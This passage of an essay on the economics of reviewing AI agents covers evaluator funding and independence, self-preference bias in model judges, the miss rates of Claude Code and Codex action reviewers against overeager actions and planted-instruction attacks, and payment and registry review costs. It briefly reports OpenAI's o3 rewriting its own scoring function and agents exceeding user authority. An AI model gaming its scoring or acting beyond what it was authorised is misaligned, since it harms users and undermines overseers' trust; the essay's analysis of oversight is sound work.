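There is also disagreement about whether other ways of paying work better. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ones. It points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage-backed ones at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the ratings contained information, though they could still all have been too generous.

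Investors can bias ratings too, because those who already own a bond would like it to be rated well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which raters leaned towards ratings that suited their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. Similarly, a business that has already built its work around an extension might prefer a reviewer that doesn't raise concerns about it.

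The bond result is useful for AI review because the effect grew with the money at stake. A reviewer has little reason to flatter a hobbyist who pays $16 once, but much more reason to flatter a software company it wants to keep as a customer because the company submits thousands of extensions a year. Large companies' extensions also usually reach the most users.

### Who pays to evaluate an AI company

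The largest fees will likely come from the companies that build the models behind agents. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consultancy Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators will try to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models, assess whether the models behave as intended, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

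Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company, when it announced the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

Accenture's main conflict may come from selling its own clients help with using Claude, rather than from Anthropic's money. If Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code. A damaging evaluation could therefore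 hurt Accenture's consulting sales as well as its relationship with Anthropic.

Accenture's own investment means that Anthropic doesn't cover the whole cost, but Accenture presumably hopes to earn the money back by evaluating other AI companies. Accenture gains from seeming easy to work with if those companies choose their evaluators freely, but it gains more from seeming rigorous if regulators or the public care who did the evaluation.

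METR, the nonprofit whose transcripts Hall and Thompson used to test AI reviewers, runs on donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. But it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

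Free tokens are partly unavoidable because an evaluator has to run a model to test it. Providing tokens for an evaluation is a bit like letting an inspector into a factory. Tokens for other research look more like a donation. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several AI companies gave METR free access for research even when it wasn't running a particular evaluation. The amounts can be large for a nonprofit, as METR's $400,000 investigation shows.

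In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company thinks evaluators need, including having no equity in the developer they evaluate and no financial dependence on it. Because of the tokens, METR meets the equity condition more clearly than the one about dependence.

### The case against METR

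Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question with a flat no. The essay appeared before the October announcement, in response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Its main objections are:

- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.
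- METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.
- Tokens are worth money, so accepting them is a form of payment.
- METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor home.

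Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies a broader version of the argument to donors. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil or tobacco companies.

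The donor link is a weaker conflict of interest than the one in Gujarat, where a plant could dismiss an auditor who reported too much pollution. Coefficient Giving has no direct control of that kind over METR's reports, and Gyges admits to having no proof that the RAND money was meant for METR from the start. METR's supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, which don't fit Bak-Coleman's pattern well. Neither critic gives an example of METR softening a finding, but this is only mildly reassuring because an outsider would struggle to notice one.

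The objection about access is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement much as a Gujarat plant could dismiss its auditor. The company's control over access also limited what an early report could disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other AI developers.

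METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly where, but they have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. METR's independence matters more because outsiders can't check the evidence.

METR's supporters can reply that nobody has offered anything better. A government could pay for evaluators and require companies to give them access, but until one does, an evaluator needs money from donors or companies and permission from the company it evaluates. If it refused both, the public would have only what the company says about itself. This is a good argument for METR doing the work, but it doesn't support Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who can force a bank to show them its records.

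### Letting someone else assign the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The developer would no longer choose the firm or pay it directly.

| Arrangement | Who pays the reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer |
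|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat during the experiment | A central pool | A random draw |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, while AI companies supply tokens | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Proposed clearinghouse | AI companies, through the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |

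A company that expects a bad result can stay out of an opt-in scheme, whereas Gujarat's factories faced closure if they didn't submit an audit. There may also be too few firms to assign. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, but only a handful of organisations know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and some of them already work for the companies they would have to audit. There is also little experience to draw on. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

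Illinois will not let large frontier developers opt out of review. It is the first American state to require them to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developers do, Illinois will have roughly the system Gujarat had before the experiment, when the law also required a yearly audit by an outside firm. Developers could avoid this without a new law by agreeing to let a third party draw an auditor from a list and to pay a fixed price into a common fund.

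### When a model reviews its maker's agents

An AI company can also review its own agents with its own models, as Anthropic does in Claude Code and OpenAI does with the coding agents its staff use. The company gains if its agents look safe, so it has the same conflict of interest as any firm that audits itself. The reviewing model may also be biased, because language models tend to rate text they wrote more highly.

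*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by comparing the scores of nine reviewing models with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. The human scores made it possible to distinguish bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family, which matters because a company's reviewer and its agent are often different versions of one product line.

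Strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are correct, according to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. When a strong model was wrong, though, it was especially likely to stick with its own answer. Having the model reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias but used more output tokens.

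Both studies used models that are now old, and both tested judgments of which answer was better, whereas a reviewer of agents has to decide whether an action is dangerous. A model that favours its own prose might still flag the deletion of a database as dangerous. In Hall and Thompson's tests, three OpenAI models were among the reviewers that caught OpenAI's o3 rewriting its own scoring function. But that case was blatant, and a bias would matter more in doubtful ones.

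The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from a different company, but an AI company would then have to show its agents' logs, which may contain unreleased research, to a competitor's model. The competitor's model may also refuse the job, as two Claude models did in Hall and Thompson's tests. The company could keep its logs private by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though the best open-weight models are somewhat less capable.

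A cheaper first step is to measure the bias. An outside tester could collect equally difficult harmful transcripts from two companies' agents, remove anything that names the maker, and check whether each company's reviewer misses more of the transcripts from its own company's agents. If a reviewer missed 10% of those and 5% of the rival's, the tester would need about 430 transcripts from each company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading them twice with Claude Fable 5.2, at 100,000 tokens per transcript, would cost about $1,400, but finding and labelling the 860 transcripts would cost far more.

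## What do users and merchants pay when each action or payment is checked?

If the shop owner from the first example has a Claude Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan, checking the command that deletes the photographs adds nothing to the bill. In August, Anthropic stopped charging customers on those plans for the tokens that Claude Code's classifier uses. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an update on September 19 moved the check to the server by default and also ended the charge for Enterprise customers and developers who pay by the token.

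Some users can still pay for checks. If the server doesn't review a session, for example because a company's network gateway drops the review request, Claude Code sends separate requests to the classifier, which go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic counts these requests towards usage on Enterprise plans and on accounts that pay by the token. At Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million tokens, a check that reads 20,000 tokens of transcript costs 4 cents, or 0.4 cents if the text is already in the cache.

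OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. The checks are free and don't count towards usage limits for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. OpenAI doesn't say the checks are free for developers who connect Codex to an account billed by the token, so those developers probably pay for them.

When an AI company doesn't charge for each check, it covers the cost from subscriptions. A customer whose agent needs ten checks a day then pays the same as one whose agent needs a thousand, and each extra check raises the company's costs without raising its revenue.

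### What the two reviewers check

Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can edit files in agreed folders and run local commands but can't reach the internet. The reviewer sees only requests to go beyond those limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

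At half a cent per review, checking all 10,000 actions would cost $50 and checking 720 costs $3.60. Checking fewer actions saves money but can leave harmful ones unreviewed, because an agent can do damage without leaving the sandbox. If the shop owner had made the photo folder Codex's working folder, Codex could delete the originals without review, whereas Claude Code would send the same command to its classifier.

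Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same text, mostly from the cache, and generates reasoning before giving its answer. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of missed overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised, from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

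| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without model review | Reading files, edits in the working folder, commands that match narrow rules | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic attacks using planted instructions |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

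The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Both companies have since changed their models.

A harder test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Many actions never reached the classifier because file edits in the working folder skip it, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that did. The results show that the 17% depends heavily on which cases are tested. They don't show how often auto mode fails in everyday work, because these were pressure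 tests on an older model.

The value of a review also depends on the agent. Anthropic paid the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack both products with planted instructions. Without a reviewer, 19% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review cut this to 5.8%. Only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without a reviewer, and none did with auto mode. A reviewer therefore had far fewer of these attacks left to prevent for a customer using Claude. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the firm had developed the attacks against an earlier Claude model, but it is plausible that an agent that resists manipulation needs less review.

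### Paying per user

A company can also pay a fixed fee for software that supervises its agents. Microsoft sells Agent 365 at a list price of $15 per user per month, or as part of a larger $99 package. The fee covers every agent that the user runs, sponsors or manages. Other Microsoft cloud subscriptions include a basic register of a customer's agents, but the customer needs the paid licence for features such as detecting and blocking threats or stopping agents from leaking data. Many of the paid features are access rules and logs, so at most part of the $15 pays for AI review.

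A company with 200 users pays $36,000 a year at that price, whether it has 200 agents or 20,000. It may have to spend more to qualify, because Microsoft requires large companies to have its E5 subscription or two separate security suites first.

At half a cent per review, $15 would buy 3,000 reviews, or about 140 per working day. The fixed fee would be cheaper for a company with very busy agents, but not for one whose agents take few actions.

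A deployer that pays per review saves money by reviewing less. Under a fixed fee, the deployer wants as much review as it can get, but the seller saves money by making each review shallower. If agents' activity keeps growing several-fold a year, the seller will have to check less, raise the fee or start charging for use. Microsoft's licensing terms say that Agent 365 has no consumption-based costs "yet".

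### Why a deployer might switch the reviewer off

A deployer, like OpenAI with its internal agents, bears much of the loss when an agent makes a mistake, so it has a better reason to buy review than a registry does. For example, if a shop owner's agent deletes the shop's photographs, the owner has to pay for new ones.

Many users turn off safeguards. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 43% of active command-line users had created rules that let an agent run almost anything, such as one allowing any Python command. Most of these users were probably avoiding approval prompts, not an AI reviewer, so fewer may opt out now that auto mode is the default. In that mode, Claude Code ignores these broad rules, so the commands still go to the AI reviewer.

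Users may still be tempted to skip checks when tokens are free, because waiting can cost more than the tokens would. Suppose an agent needs 150 checks a day, and each takes two seconds and costs half a cent. The checks would cost 75 cents a day, but if a programmer earning $60 an hour sits and waits for them, the five lost minutes cost $5. The cost is much lower if the programmer does something else in the meantime.

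People may consider turning review off even if its usage only looks high. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer noticed that the reviewer was taking far more turns than the models their company had chosen. The dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month, which would have cost about $60 if each had been a half-cent review. One reply suggested disabling Auto-review or loosening the company's policies. OpenAI recommends adding narrow rules for routine commands, such as running a project's tests, which is a safer way to reduce the number of reviews.

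Deployers have the least incentive to pay for review when the agent harms someone else. Suppose one in 100,000 actions by a shop's agent leaks customers' addresses, which costs the shop $500 and its customers $20,000. Reviewing 100,000 actions costs $500. A reviewer that stops 90% of leaks saves the shop an average of $450, so the shop loses money by using it, even though the average saving for the shop and its customers together is $18,450.

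### How card fees pay for fraud checks

When a customer pays by card, the shop receives a little less than the price. The bank that issued the card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the company that processes the payment share the difference, and use part of it to cover fraud checks and some fraud losses. Shops set their prices to cover these fees, so customers who never use an agent also help pay for checks on purchases made by agents.

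For example, a small online shop might pay a fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents per sale, or $1.75 on a $50 order. An AI review at half a cent would use up only 0.3% of that fee. Blocking a good order is the bigger worry. If the shop makes 20% on the sale, blocking one $50 order costs it $10, as much as 2,000 reviews.

The merchant also bears many of the fraud losses. If a cardholder denies making an online purchase, the bank can reverse the payment (a chargeback), and a merchant that has already sent the goods loses both the goods and the money. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* explains that the same rules apply to purchases by agents. The merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or the payment went through an authenticated process that moves fraud losses to the bank. Disputes over agents' purchases also count towards the totals that Visa and Mastercard use to monitor merchants, even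 if an outside guarantee repays the merchant. Chargeflow sells help with chargebacks, so it benefits when merchants worry about them.

### What the agent-payment schemes add

Card rules are written for purchases that a person is present to confirm, or that a merchant charges under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. An agent that picks a shop its user has never heard of fits neither case, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* points out. The card networks are therefore adding ways to identify an agent and record its instructions.

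Since April 2026, Visa's rules have required identity verification and a substitute card number for agents' purchases. Payment companies call this number a token, but it is unrelated to language models' tokens. The rules also require payment instructions set by the cardholder and storage of order confirmations for 120 days, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* describes a similar programme, Agent Pay, which gives agents their own substitute card numbers.

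Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), such mandates are meant to prove that a person authorised a purchase before the agent made it. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent serves the same purpose.

These schemes make part of the review very cheap. If the mandate is for "fifty plain T-shirts, at most $300, from this supplier", a few lines of code can reject an order for five hundred. If it is for "some nice shirts for the summer range", software can check the signature, but a language model or a person has to judge the order. Someone also has to show the bank the mandate. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

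### Payments of a few cents

Card fees make very small purchases impractical. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, a shop would pay about 30 cents in fees on a two-cent sale. Agents that buy data or computing from other programs can instead use x402, a payment system named after the web's "payment required" error code.

A purchase through x402 works as follows.

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as today's weather data.
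2. The server replies with a price.
3. The agent sends a signed payment.
4. A company called a facilitator verifies the signature, screens the payment and settles it on a blockchain.
5. The server delivers the data.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that runs a facilitator, gives each seller 1,000 free blockchain transactions a month and charges $0.001 for each one after that. PayAI, a competitor, charges the same after 10,000 free transactions. Coinbase's fee includes screening for addresses that are under sanctions or look high-risk. This screening can stop a payment to a known criminal, but it doesn't check whether the agent needed what it bought.

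x402 handled about 75.4 million transactions worth $24.2 million in the 30 days to August 24, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Price an x402 API in USDC* (2026). The average payment was therefore 32 cents. Reviewing every one at half a cent would have cost about $377,000, or 1.6% of the money that changed hands. That is five times what the same number of transactions would cost at Coinbase's rate of $0.001.

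| Payment | Settlement fee of $0.001 | AI review at half a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 5% | 25% |
| 32 cents | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| $5 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| $50 | 0.002% | 0.01% |

The last column also shows how often payments must be wrong for review to be worth its price. Stopping a wrong two-cent payment saves at most two cents, so even a perfect reviewer pays for itself only if more than 25% of such payments are wrong. For $50 payments, the threshold is one in 10,000.

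A cheaper review, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 reads 1,000 tokens about a payment and writes 50, costs about 0.0125 cents, or 0.6% of a two-cent payment. But 1,000 tokens can hold little more than the order and the mandate, so the model can't check the agent's history for a planted instruction.

Deployers can also avoid reviewing payments one by one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 two-cent payments, worth $200 in total.

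| Approach | Cost of checking | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review every payment at half a cent | $50 | The reviewer makes mistakes |
| Set a spending limit | Almost nothing | The agent wastes money below the limit |
| Review the mandate once, then match payments to it with code | About 5 cents | Purchases fit the mandate but are useless |
| Review payments in batches of 1,000 | About 60 cents | The agent spends up to $20 before each verdict |
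| Review a random 1% | 50 cents | Rare problems escape the sample |
| Use fixed rules only | Almost nothing | The rules don't anticipate the problem |

A spending limit is the simplest protection against large losses. If an agent got stuck in a loop making 2-cent purchases, a limit of $5 a day would stop it after 250 of them, whatever it was buying.

Reviewing the mandate is the cheapest way to use a language model, because the model reads one document instead of 10,000 payments. The 5-cent estimate assumes a strong model and a short mandate. The reviewer could require a named supplier, a maximum price and an end date, which ordinary code could then enforce. This doesn't work if the mandate is vague, because the code would have nothing definite to compare each payment with.

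Batching reduces the cost of both review and settlement. Coinbase lets a seller collect signed vouchers and claim thousands of payments in one blockchain transaction. Settling all 10,000 payments separately would cost $9 after the free allowance, while settling them in ten batches would cost nothing. Sonnet 5.5 can also review a list of 1,000 payments at once for about 6 cents, assuming 30 tokens per payment. Reviewing payments together lets the model spot patterns that no single payment would reveal, such as the agent buying the same data 400 times.

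Sampling works well only for common problems. If 5% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 100 payments will almost certainly include at least one of them, but if only 1% are wrong, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none.

For payments this small, a spending limit, fixed rules and a batch review together would cost less than $1 and leave little money at risk. This holds only if the buyer can lose no more than the price. A two-cent file could contain malware, so the deployer needs a review of whether to open it, and that review may be worth far more than two cents.

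### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the shop owner's agent orders five hundred T-shirts instead of fifty and pays with a Visa card. According to Chargeflow, Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does but set no special procedure for disputing an agent's purchase. So if the supplier accepted a valid payment and sent what the agent ordered, the owner would probably have to keep the shirts or rely on the supplier's returns policy.

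The owner could argue that the agent had no authority to buy five hundred. Visa's requirement to keep instructions and order confirmations would help if the instruction said "fifty". The records will often settle less. TinyFish describes an agent that books the wrong flight under the instruction "under $500 at travel merchants". The payment meets the instruction, so resolving the dispute would require records of what the user asked for and why the agent chose that flight.

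A purchase can also be useless without breaking any instruction. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* describes a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with only a one-hour connection to clear customs and recheck bags. No spending limit or signature check would catch this. A language model could catch it by reading the itinerary before the agent paid, and the half-cent review would cost almost nothing compared with the ticket.

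| What went wrong | Who bears the loss under current card terms |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card through an agent | The merchant, or the bank if an authenticated process shifts the loss |
| A registered agent made a mistake with a Visa card | The cardholder, though how to dispute it is unsettled |
| An agent made a mistake that American Express's protection covers | Not the cardholder; the merchant's position is unclear |

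Chargeflow reports that no rule makes the agent's platform liable. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the split of liability between merchant, bank and platform as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. Mastercard asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay for a mistaken order. Justt's *The Chargeback Liability Gap* says negotiations over a new European Union payments law could produce an answer.

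The merchant has good reason to pay for fraud checks but little reason to question a mistaken order, because it earns more from selling five hundred shirts than fifty. The cardholder has the strongest reason to want a review but may not know how the agent chose what to buy. The platform is best placed to check because it has the user's request and the agent's log, but it bears none of the loss under the card rules. It may still check purchases to keep its customers, as Google does in Chrome.

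For small purchases, settling a dispute can cost more than the mistake. One minute of a person's time at $60 an hour costs $1, about three times the average x402 payment. A seller would save money by refunding such payments without asking why, as long as it limited how many refunds each buyer could claim. Buyers depend on the seller for refunds because no card issuer can reverse a payment settled on a blockchain.

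## Can shared public infrastructure carry the cost?

A check on the image converter that the agent installed could help everyone who might install it, while a check on whether the agent should order fifty T-shirts or five hundred helps only one shop. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A published verdict on an extension is close to a public good, because once a reviewer has posted it, each additional user can look it up for almost nothing.

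Registries can share verdicts through a common list. Each registry looks up a new extension's hash in the list, as ClawHub did with VirusTotal's, and reviews the extension only if its hash isn't there.

Suppose ten registries each list 50,000 extensions, a scan costs 2.5 cents, and the reviewer flags 37.8% of extensions, as ClawScan did. Suppose also that each flag costs $5 of someone's time. The saving from sharing reviews depends on how much the catalogues overlap. If 60% of each catalogue appears on all ten registries and the rest appears nowhere else, there are 30,000 + (10 × 20,000) = 230,000 different extensions to review.

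| | Ten separate reviews | One shared review, identical catalogues | One shared review, 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | $12,500 | $1,250 | $5,750 |
| Human follow-up | $945,000 | $94,500 | $434,700 |
| Total | $957,500 | $95,750 | $440,450 |

Sharing saves registries 90% when their catalogues are identical and 54% when they partly overlap. Nearly all of the saving is people's time, so registries gain much more from sharing the results of human follow-up than from sharing the scans.

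Matching by hash works only if every registry packs files the same way. An attacker can also defeat it by adding a space to each copy of a malicious skill, so that none matches a stored verdict. Hashing each file separately helps, because the reviewer then has to read only the altered file and consider how it fits with the others.

### What registries and deployers can't share

Most reviews of actions are useful only once. A command that deletes a folder of photographs may or may not be harmful, depending on what the shop owner asked for and whether there is a backup. No other deployer will face quite the same situation, and the owner may not want strangers to read the log. Deployers can still share some findings, such as the address of a website that serves malware.

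Verdicts on extensions also become outdated, because a publisher can change what an extension does after the review, sometimes without changing its files, as with money-radar. A shared verdict should include its date and the name of the model that produced it, and should expire. If verdicts expired after a month, scanning the 230,000 extensions would cost $69,000 a year, or $6,900 per registry. Rescans would still miss some changes made between scans.

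Registries that share a reviewer also share its blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of malicious skills. If ten registries use ten independent reviewers, a malicious skill submitted to all of them gets into one on average. If they share one reviewer, the average is the same, but 10% of malicious skills get into all ten registries and the rest get into none. An attacker who finds a way past the shared reviewer can use it on every registry at once.

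Some of the money saved by sharing could pay for a second reviewer of a different kind. If the two made independent mistakes, only 1% of malicious skills would get past both, and the extra scan would cost each of the ten registries a quarter of a cent. Real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller, and adding a second reviewer would increase false alarms.

### Why registries may not pay for it voluntarily

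The earlier model of how much review a platform buys also shows why a shared service is hard to fund. The same extension has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, but suppose ten registries now share that loss equally. If one registry alone pays for review and publishes the verdict, it spends 46 cents, because it counts only its own tenth of the loss. That leaves an expected loss of $1 across all ten registries, or 10 cents each.

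If all ten registries split the bill, it makes sense for them to spend 69 cents in total. Each pays 6.9 cents and has an expected loss of 1 cent, for a total of 7.9 cents each. This is better for everyone, including the nine registries that would otherwise pay nothing and lose 10 cents.

But each registry would do better still by dropping out. If the other nine keep paying, it can read the verdicts for free and has an expected loss of only about 1.1 cents. The nine could hide the verdicts from registries that don't pay, but users of those registries would then lose the protection.

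### How software registries get their money

Many agent extensions already depend on shared infrastructure in the form of public registries for ordinary software. An MCP server, for example, is often a package on npm or on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. In September 2025, eight organisations that run or fund such infrastructure warned in a joint statement, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025), that a few organisations were paying most of the costs while most large users paid nothing. Companies pay for some registries, as GitHub does for npm, while non-profit foundations run others on grants and donations.

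A public registry can depend heavily on one source of funding. Packagist, the main registry for the PHP language, covers more than half of its expenses with a single commercial product made by the company behind it, according to its announcement of a sponsorship programme. Donated hosting helps, but "people cannot be cached," as Sonatype's *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability* puts it, and a registry also needs staff to investigate malicious packages and help publishers recover their accounts.

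A follow-up letter, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), projects that registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026 and puts their costs at millions of dollars a year. It reports that PyPI is gaining nearly 900 packages a day, about two and a half times as many as in 2025. It also announces a working group on funding.

A first review of 900 new packages a day, at 2.5 cents each, would cost about $8,200 a year in tokens, too little to strain the budget of a registry that size. Staffing is the harder problem. Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* reports that registries identified more than 845,000 malicious packages between 2019 and early 2025, and that the median time to remove one approached 39 hours. Registries spend most of their money on keeping the service running and responding to abuse, which leaves little for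 preventing attacks.

Reviewers add to the load on registries because they have to download what they review. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* lists security scanners among the sources of excessive traffic at Maven Central, the main registry for Java. If reviewers shared their verdicts, registries would have to serve fewer of these downloads.

### Who runs the official MCP registry

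The official registry for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers passes the cost of review to others. It stores descriptions of servers and links to their code, but not the code itself. According to the MCP documentation, the registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. Some of those package registries signed the letters saying they were short of money.

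Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A small working group runs the registry. The group's April 2026 charter names two leads, Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok, and two other members (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry FAQ*, the maintainers are volunteers with no formal on-call duty, and users should expect that the registry could be down for more than a day.

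It is less clear who pays for the hosting. According to a 2025 note in the Model Context Protocol registry's code, costs were "quite low" and Anthropic was happy to cover them "in the short term." The foundation may have taken over the bill since then.

Reading all 19,388 public MCP servers in Stein's count once, at 2.5 cents each, would cost about $485, so token costs can't explain why the registry doesn't scan. But if a reviewer flagged the same share as ClawScan, the volunteers would have about 7,300 flags to check, which would take about 610 hours at five minutes each. Some servers also run on their publishers' own machines, so an outside reviewer can't read their code. Antanavicius told Socket, a security firm, that the project was postponing source-code scanning until after its first version.

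### Donations and free credits

Alpha-Omega, another fund within the Linux Foundation, pays for security work on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. It has given more than $20 million in over 70 grants since 2022 and has an annual budget of more than $7 million. In March, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two of their subsidiaries gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) (Linux Foundation, 2026). Even if Alpha-Omega received all the money, it would cover less than two years of the fund's budget.

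A donation can pay for a service that a great many people use. The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet for signs of attack and sends free daily reports to security teams covering 175 countries and to more than 9,000 network owners. The Internet Society reported a $400,000 grant to Shadowserver, which is about $44 per network owner but doesn't cover all of its costs. A shared list of verdicts on extensions could work in much the same way.

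AI companies can also donate tokens. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) committed up to $100 million in credits so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The project reviews ordinary software, not agents, but it is an example of a donor paying for far more AI review than human follow-up.

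By May 22, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). Some of the reports were probably only days old, so the share should have risen since. Even so, the model could find flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

If fixing each flaw took one day at $60 an hour, fixing the other 1,499 would cost about $720,000, less than a fifth of the cash Anthropic gave. The total may therefore matter less than whether the money reaches the few people who know each project's code well enough to repair it, many of whom are volunteers with other jobs.

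Anthropic later added $35 million for open-source security, again in credits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the grants will help pay for patching and for automating it, which addresses the backlog more directly. But recipients can spend the credits only on Claude. If many projects rely on the same donated model, their reviews share the blind spots described above, and the projects may have to stop reviewing when the credits run out.

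### Taxes

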